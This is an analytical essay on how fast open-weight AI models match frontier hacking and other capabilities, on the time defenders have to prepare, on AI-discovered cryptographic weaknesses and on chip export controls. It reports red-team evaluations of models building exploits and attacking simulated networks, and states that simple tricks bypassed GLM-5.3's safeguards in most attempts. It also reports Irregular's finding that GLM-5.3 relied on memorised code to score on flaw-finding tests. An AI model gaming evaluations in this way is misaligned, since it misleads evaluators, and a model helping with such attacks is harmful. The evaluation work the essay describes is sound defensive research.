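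A government can monitor the strongest models by watching only the few companies that can afford the largest data centres. But to keep a particular skill out of reach, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch everyone who could build or run a model with that skill, and that group grows as costs fall. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that the compute to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost two years later. At that rate, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost $100,000 after six years, and inspectors would have to check university departments and small businesses as well.

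Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, governments could guard large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Their controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

Toner thinks the argument must go further than some supporters of open models seem to take it, because the attackers would still exist. She wants to lengthen buffers in two ways. Developers can delay wide access, for example by keeping new models closed for a while, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities sooner, partly through trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. When OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that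 capability had already begun.

Suppose an open-weight model matches a dangerous capability four months after the capability first appears, and hospitals need 24 months to prepare. If hospitals start on the day the capability appears, they are exposed for 20 months. If researchers forecast it six months ahead, hospitals start at once, and developers delay the open model by three months, the exposure falls to 11 months. Each month of warning or delay removes a month of exposure, unless a hospital spends that month debating its budget instead of preparing.

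When Toner presses advocates of nonproliferation, many say they want something similar, such as a delay of a year or two. The main disagreement is over dangers for which no good defence arrives in time. Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict access to a model with an expert virologist's skills, whereas Toner expects the restriction to fail sooner or later. She admits that her own strategy could also fail, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer in which to prepare.

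### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues provide a framework for deciding how to use the time before capabilities spread. They divide the path to harm into five stages: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Safeguards and limits on release act on the first two stages. *Adaptation* acts on the other three, and takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them. Of its three forms, *avoidance* makes harmful use less likely, *defence* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage when it succeeds.

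Suppose a criminal gang uses a downloaded model to write convincing emails to a hospital's staff. The gang hopes to steal a password, lock the patient records and demand a ransom.

The hospital can make an attack harder to attempt by keeping its employees' names and contact details off the public internet, which is a form of avoidance. Another form is for governments to agree to prosecute such gangs across borders, so that operating from abroad offers less protection.

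Defenders assume that malicious emails will reach the hospital anyway. The hospital can train its staff to recognize them and install software that flags suspicious messages. It can also limit access to the most sensitive records to a few employees, and require a colleague's approval each time one of them opens those records. Other hospitals can warn it about attacks they have seen.

If the gang still gets in, the hospital can limit the harm to patients by keeping recent offline copies of its records and practising how to work on paper. Backup generators would help if attackers hit the power grid instead. A compensation scheme could spread the cost, so one successful attack doesn't bankrupt a small hospital.

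Measures that reduce the number of attacks, their success rate and the damage each one does multiply each other's effects. Suppose gangs make 200 attempts a year on a country's hospitals, 10% succeed, and each success closes a hospital for 20 days, for a total of 400 days of closure. Halving all three numbers would reduce the total to 50 days. If cheap AI multiplied the number of attempts by eight, the same improvements would only keep the total at 400 days.

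Responding after harm occurs is much less effective when the harm is irreversible. After an attack on a hospital, backups can restore locked records but can't make stolen records private again.

### The case against extraordinary intervention

In an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should invest in this kind of preparation, which they call *resilience*, before restricting AI companies. They think an intervention needs stronger justification if it responds to predicted instead of demonstrated harm, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models seems to meet at least the last two conditions, since it was an executive decision that restricted a developer and its customers.

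Nuclear nonproliferation required international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could partly enforce it because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI, because the core techniques are well known and rivals can match new capabilities within months. A government serious about stopping the spread of advanced AI would have to control open-weight releases, then ordinary online access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to say where the controls would stop.

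The contrast with uranium is more convincing for existing capabilities than for new ones. Advanced chips are physical objects, like uranium, and few companies can make them. Developers currently need huge numbers of these chips to train a frontier model. Toner therefore thinks chip export controls could limit how many organizations reach the frontier, though they can't stop someone from running a small model in a basement. Kapoor and Narayanan consider those controls a modest intervention.

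People who hold this view also think nonproliferation is brittle. If a country relied on it and someone found a much cheaper way to train models, its hospitals and power companies would suddenly need defences they had never built.

Kapoor and Narayanan take their historical examples mostly from computing. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer for releasing it. Courts and later administrations relaxed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. When the early internet allowed teenagers to bring down major websites, the industry responded with better testing, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this transition was painful and that government help might have eased it.

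Resilience can have some of the features its proponents object to in other approaches. For instance, they recommend screening synthetic DNA orders, which would burden sellers and biologists who have done nothing wrong to prevent an attack that may never come. Resilience also moves costs from AI companies to others. A hospital that buys better security, for example, is paying partly for a danger that AI developers created.

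Kapoor and Narayanan point out that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company by order. This may be one reason governments have done so little to prepare. Even an obvious danger may not prompt quick action. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood.

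### Comparing the buffer with the time a defence needs

Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months on average. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that the signatories called this period the "defenders' window".

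Anthropic's models have found flaws in open-source software much faster than people can fix them, even though patching should be one of the faster defences because a developer can send a fix to every user over the internet. According to the company's running count (Anthropic, 2026), a year of searching had produced 37,966 suspected flaws by November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight.

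That share should rise, since some reports were only days old. Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step, so paying more reviewers would probably help. But maintainers also have to write the fixes, and users have to install them. A hospital, for example, may be reluctant to restart a machine that patients need. If attackers got an open model with the same skills four months after Anthropic did, most of these flaws would probably still be unfixed.

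Vaccines usually take longer than four months to reach the public. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from when scientists published the virus's genome. A laboratory also can't make a vaccine against an engineered virus until someone has identified it. Toner therefore suggests preparations that would work against many diseases, such as broad-spectrum antivirals, factories that can scale up production quickly, and stockpiles of protective equipment. A government could buy masks within a few months, but developing new drugs would take much longer.

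### Withholding findings about cryptography

Organizations often need years to replace old systems. Many are now trying to replace their encryption sooner because AI models have found weaknesses in it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, according to the companies, and do not affect the US government's standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, a newer kind of encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

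The companies told the US government what they had found, restricted access to it, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Three days before their announcement, the NSA (2026), which is responsible for protecting US national security systems, advised the owners of those systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

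Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the attack affected no system in use. Before publishing, the company shared its results with government and industry and coordinated the release with HAWK's developers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). The developers withdrew HAWK from the US standards process the next day, ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reported. They could act that fast because nobody had to replace any equipment.

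Encryption already in use is much harder to change. Some of it is in hardware that owners may be unable to update after they buy it, as MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes, so they may have to replace the whole device. Deadlines for finishing the move vary widely:

| Organization | Deadline | Time from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
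| Cloudflare | End of 2027 | About 13 months |
| US federal agencies | 2030 | 3 to 4 years |
| Large organizations in the UK | 2035 | 8 to 9 years |

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, brought its date forward from 2029 the day after the NSA's warning, according to Al Bayan's *ماذا عرف عمالقة التكنولوجيا ولم يكشفوه؟*. The US government had already moved its deadline from 2035 earlier in the year, The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the British date, which comes from official guidance. So the companies that found the weaknesses expect to be safe from them years before many others. A hospital with old equipment and little money could be among the last to be protected, and it has to decide how urgently to spend without seeing the evidence.

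Even these dates depend on work that began long before the AI findings. Governments approved post-quantum standards in 2024 because they feared quantum computers, so a replacement was ready. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who said there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes. Defenders are unlikely to be lucky enough to have a fix ready for every new danger.

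The buffer also depends on how long the findings stay secret. Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but warns against assuming that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. She therefore opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser is a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products. According to the AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to suspend the research. The companies cited Goldwasser's argument in their statement and appear to be continuing.

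The companies' experience supports her view. They made their discoveries separately, within a few months of each other, though they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third laboratory could soon find them too. The announcement may even help that laboratory, because the companies said the new standards don't have these weaknesses, which suggests looking for them in older methods.

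News of a discovery can also get out early. On November 16, Anthropic privately shared a different finding, about the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, with a group of cryptographers. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that ten days later, Nature published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. By the time Anthropic published the finding on November 30, rumours had made it sound much worse than it was. Outside experts judged that it did not break the standards in practice.

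For some information, the time to prepare may already be over. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can decrypt it. A hospital that changes its encryption in 2030 will protect the genetic tests it sends from then on, but not those that somebody copied in 2026.

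## How quickly and cheaply frontier capabilities spread

The time a hospital has to prepare depends on how soon anyone can download a model as good as today's best closed ones. Estimates of this capability lag for 2026 range from about two to seven months, partly because researchers test different skills and count the months differently. A short lag can be misleading, since a model only four months behind can still fail at most of what the newest models can do.

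### Counting the months

Researchers can measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same tests and counting the time between the two. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index puts old and new models on a common scale.

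Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3, Raschka put the lag at 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. The 93-day figure measures how dated the best open model had become, rather than the 64 days Moonshot took to catch up.

Open models' lag behind the frontier at release shows no steady trend. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The lag also depends on which open models a user will accept. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3, so a bank that refuses Chinese models is almost three months further behind than one that accepts them.

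### AISI's tests of hacking ability

General indexes are a poor measure of dangerous skills, which matter most to people who fear open models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured one such skill, hacking, in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on two kinds of hacking test.

One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve the easiest 18. The hardest eight required an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

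GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The newsletter Import AI (2026) places V4-Pro a little lower, between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so by that estimate the lag could be up to eight months.

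The other test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

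AISI concluded from these results that open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro. In the network attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was new.

AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't tune them to get the most out of them. It also notes that the simulated network had no defenders and that models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI ran fewer network simulations than short tasks, and it treats the longer lag found in the simulations as weaker evidence.

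The most important limit is that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with the closed models of February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

### Kimi K3 and complete exploits

An *exploit* is a program that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner doesn't want. Many models can show that a flaw exists, but building an exploit that gives an attacker control is much harder.

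ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs inside web pages. It splits the work into 16 abilities and checks each one automatically (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). The abilities range from reaching the flaw to *arbitrary code execution*, which lets the attacker run any program in the V8 process.

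The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 on July 23 relied on this test and on "The Last Ones". UK AISI / CAISI gave these results, except for the leaders' ExploitBench average, which comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws (of 41) on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
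| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the full network attack in one of ten runs, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access.

The joint evaluation found a wider gap than readers might expect from AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months because it compared Kimi K3 with the newest closed models, whereas AISI had looked for the older closed model that an open one resembled. An open model can match a closed model from February and still be far behind one from April.

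The evaluation was also preliminary. The hosting arrangements for Kimi K3 allowed only a few tests, and the estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. The evaluators switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so paying customers would have got less help with hacking from them than the table suggests.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters even for a single pair of models:

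| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The mathematics test is too easy to separate the two models. PortBench is harder, and CAISI keeps it private, so developers can't train a model on its answers. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between those of two newer models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

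CAISI combines such tests into one score by estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves half the tasks at a given difficulty, a model 400 points ahead solves about 91% of them. GLM-5.2 was six months behind in overall ability by this method, but only four months behind in hacking.

### GLM-5.3

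One explanation for Kimi K3's weak exploits was that its developer had relied on distillation, training the model on Claude's outputs. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking for another model to learn. If that explanation was right, open models might have stayed behind in hacking for a long time.

Z.ai's next model made that less likely. In August the company launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks of safety testing. According to its download page, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai had the model practise on a much larger range of simulated tasks, and its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to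 54.4% in Z.ai's own tests, compared with 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5.

Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In September, the US government's CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

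Anthropic published its own tests on September 29. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, gives the main figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 solved 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

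Anthropic sells a competing product and has warned about open weights before, so it had reasons to stress the danger. But its figures are also awkward for the company, because an open model came close to Mythos Preview on this test in about three months. In May, Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had expected models at that level to become widely available in 6 to 12 months.

Mythos Preview's 56 successes in 410 attempts amount to a 14% success rate. Cheng and colleagues reported an earlier result in which it achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, or about half. That figure counts each flaw the model exploited at least once in several attempts. A model that had ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws and succeeded exactly once on 20 of them would score 49% by flaws and 5% by attempts. Two models with similar success rates per attempt could therefore differ a lot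 in how many flaws they can exploit.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, found a larger difference. GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment. GLM-5.3's result was still the best Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular's earlier *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but did not finish any attacks.

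Some of GLM-5.3's success at finding software flaws came from memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original program can spot what has changed, but this won't help it with unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory may inflate the scores of both open and closed models. Memory doesn't explain all of GLM-5.3's success, however, because Anthropic's researchers used it to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer.

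### Why the estimates differ

In October, Epoch AI reported what looks like a longer lag for the same model. Barry compared models on Epoch's index of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March at 157 and GPT-5.5 from April at 162 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The newest closed models had reached 171.

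Epoch's estimate seems to differ from CAISI's four months mostly because Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already about two months old. Counting back from the model's release in August gives a lag of four to five months. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview, a model from April, points to about the same figure.

| Measurement | Open model | Closed models it matched | Lag | Counted from |
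|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Release |
| AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months | Release |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | Release |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 2 months | Release |
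| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 3 months | December 3, 2026 |

The kind of task explains much of the remaining difference. A small weakness that hardly shows in a short exercise can stop a model partway through a 32-step attack. The token limit could matter too, because a model that works slowly might succeed with more tokens. AISI checked this by repeating its short-task comparison on a larger set of 96 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, twenty times the original. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models, so the original limit doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison, at least for short tasks.

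Mantell and Stewart warn that some of Epoch's scores come from only a few tests. Because few models score near the top, a small error in one score can also change which closed model an open model matches, shifting the lag by a month or more.

A fixed set of tests becomes misleading over several years. SemiAnalysis argues that every benchmark reflects the era in which it was made. Once open and closed models both get nearly everything on a test right, their scores look equal even if one has moved far ahead on newer kinds of work.

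This may help explain why closed models' lead over open ones shrank and then grew in figures from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that the lead was 8 percentage points in January 2024, half a point that August and almost nothing in February 2025. It then grew to 3.3 points as closed models improved at reasoning.

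Mozilla also measured the lag by the length of task a model can finish with a 50% success rate, using data from the research group METR. By this measure the lag was 4.4 months, close to Epoch's average of four months for general ability, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, but the agreement with Epoch makes this figure more credible.

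Mozilla's growth estimates deserve more caution. According to them, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year, which is hard to believe while some open developers still learn from closed models' outputs.

### How the lag can shrink while the gap grows

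The lag measures time, but users care about what a model can do. If closed models improve steadily, the difference in ability is roughly

gap = lag × the frontier's progress per month.

AISI's ranges for the lag between open and closed models have midpoints of 8 months for 2025 and 5.5 months for 2026. If closed models gained 2 points a month on some scale in 2025, open models would be 16 points behind. At the same speed in 2026, the gap would shrink to 11 points. If closed models instead gained 4 points a month in 2026, the gap would grow to 22 points despite the shorter lag. With these midpoints, the gap grows if progress speeds up by more than about 45%.

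In the spring of 2026, a few months' difference between models meant a large difference in their ability to exploit software flaws. Cheng and colleagues report results from ExploitGym, a test with 898 known flaws in widely used software. With two hours per flaw, Opus 4.6 built 15 of the intended exploits, while Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6, built 157. An open model that matched Opus 4.6 in June would have been only four months behind it, but would have built about a tenth as many exploits as Mythos Preview.

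The gap in hours can also grow at a constant rate of progress. Suppose closed models can finish 10-hour tasks and this length doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates. With a lag of 4.4 months, open models can finish 5.7-hour tasks, about 4 hours less. A year later, closed models would manage about 45 hours. Even if the lag had fallen to 3 months, open models would manage 31 hours, 14 hours less. But their task length would have risen from 57% to 69% of the closed models'.

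A power company planning its defenses needs to know the lag, meaning how long it will be before criminals can download a model that hacks as well as today's best. For anyone facing an opponent with the newest closed model, the gap in capability between that model and their own matters more.

### The cost of equal performance

AISI also compared what the open and closed models cost. It counted only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt:

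| Closed model | Open model | Cost per task, closed | Cost per task, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 was about 2.5 times cheaper and V4-Pro about 45 times cheaper. A full 100-million-token run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real cost could differ. Leaving out tasks that a model sometimes failed also favours the less reliable model, because a user would also pay for its failed attempts. This hardly matters for V4-Pro, since even ten attempts at a task would cost $2.80 in total.

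More important for buyers, AISI compared each open model with an older Claude model rather than with the cheapest closed model that could do the same work. On general tasks, the difference in cost can disappear. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the cost per task on an Artificial Analysis index. The open Kimi K3 scored 60 at $0.84 per task, and the closed Grok 4.6 scored 61 at the same cost. GLM-5.3 also scored 60, at $0.68. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 but cost $2.34, more than three times as much as GLM-5.3.

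The price of a given level of ability has fallen for both open and closed models. Mozilla estimates that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell from about $20 per million tokens to about $0.40 in the three years to 2026. This fiftyfold fall averages a factor of 3.7 a year, somewhat slower than the factor of 5 to 10 that Gundlach and colleagues found for the cost of reaching a given test score. They measured a shorter, more recent period and accounted for the number of tokens each model used.

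Some difficult attacks have become cheap as well. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome. According to Kumari, the model combined the two into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and 20 minutes of a security researcher's attention. A novice might have needed much longer or failed.

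### From data centres to home computers

A four-month lag applies to people who can rent or buy enough hardware to run the largest open models. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists at least 64 AI chips. Other software can run the model on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips, but heavy use requires several such machines.

People with less hardware can only run open models that are further behind. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single chip 23 points below. The best open model of any size trailed the closed leader by three points.

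A model that fits on a single chip may still need far more memory than a home computer has. Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, is one of the smaller models Tom's Hardware mentions. It fits on one Nvidia B300 but needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, almost six times what a good laptop has. GLM-5.3-Flash, the model behind the $20.40 exploit, has 320 billion parameters, which would take up 160 gigabytes even if compressed to half a byte each. A criminal who wanted to run it privately would need a server or a much more expensive desktop computer than most people own.

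## Whether the spread can be slowed

Far fewer people can train a large open-weight model than can run one, so governments can control training more easily than use. The United States is trying to limit Chinese companies' access to the chips they use to train models, and American developers are trying to stop those companies from copying American models. Some developers also delay publishing weights while they run safety tests. These measures can postpone the next open model, but they don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

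### Chips in overseas data centres

Since 2022, companies have needed a US licence to ship Nvidia's H100 chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, confirmed in May 2026 guidance that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need one too (BIS, 2026). But Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this the "path of least resistance". One provider, the Singapore company Megaspeed, serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

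A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will give Chinese companies more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100s, or 330 of its newer B200s.

A developer with 750 H100 chips can test ideas or serve many customers, but can't train a flagship model in a reasonable time. China's largest models have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this speed, 750 chips would need about two years to train one of these models.

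The rule covers some obvious workarounds. It counts the combined computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, and applies even if an operator starts serving Chinese customers only after the chips arrive (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also applies to a middleman who trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the law presumes the supplier knows of a violation (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

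A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. It could use them to answer customers' questions, because each site can do its share alone, but they would be poorly suited to a large training run, in which the chips constantly exchange results. Connecting the sites would probably make them "linked".

The legal basis for restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. The bureau had supported a bill to extend its authority, which Congress hasn't passed. A successful court challenge could therefore restore remote access.

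The government has also weakened its controls by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which give Chinese developers high-end chips they would otherwise lack. Exporters must meet conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026), such as having an independent laboratory test every shipment.

Much of the burden falls on people who have no dealings with China. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient is American-owned. A Brazilian university now needs US government permission to buy its own AI servers, while an American cloud company in Brazil doesn't. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators elsewhere have to investigate their customers, and sometimes their customers'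 customers.

### GLM-5.5, Kimi K4 and Huawei's chips

The chip rule was a week old when Reuters, citing anonymous sources, described its likely effects in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American developers' improved defences against distillation, and expected the chip rule to push the release from the end of the year into early 2027 or later. The missed November date is therefore weak evidence that chip controls work, though the next few months may provide better evidence.

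Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computers it uses to train its models and prefers foreign providers. It usually goes six months between major releases, but expects that to grow to 12 or more if it loses all of its overseas compute, which would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe, where the rule also applies.

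If each Moonshot flagship is three months behind the closed frontier at release, doubling the interval between flagships from six months to 12 would add only three months to the average capability lag. With a release every six months, Moonshot's newest flagship would be between three and nine months behind, or six on average. With a release every 12 months, it would be between three and 15 months behind, or nine on average. The average lag would grow by less if Moonshot published updates in between, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or if users switched to another developer's newer model. It would grow by more if K4 were also more than three months behind at release.

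Developers can also get more out of the compute they have. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which reuses a base model of 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

Whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's matters more in the long run. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told the US broadcaster VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough capacity for training. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting their work to Huawei's Ascend chips, while Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can run reliably through long training runs.

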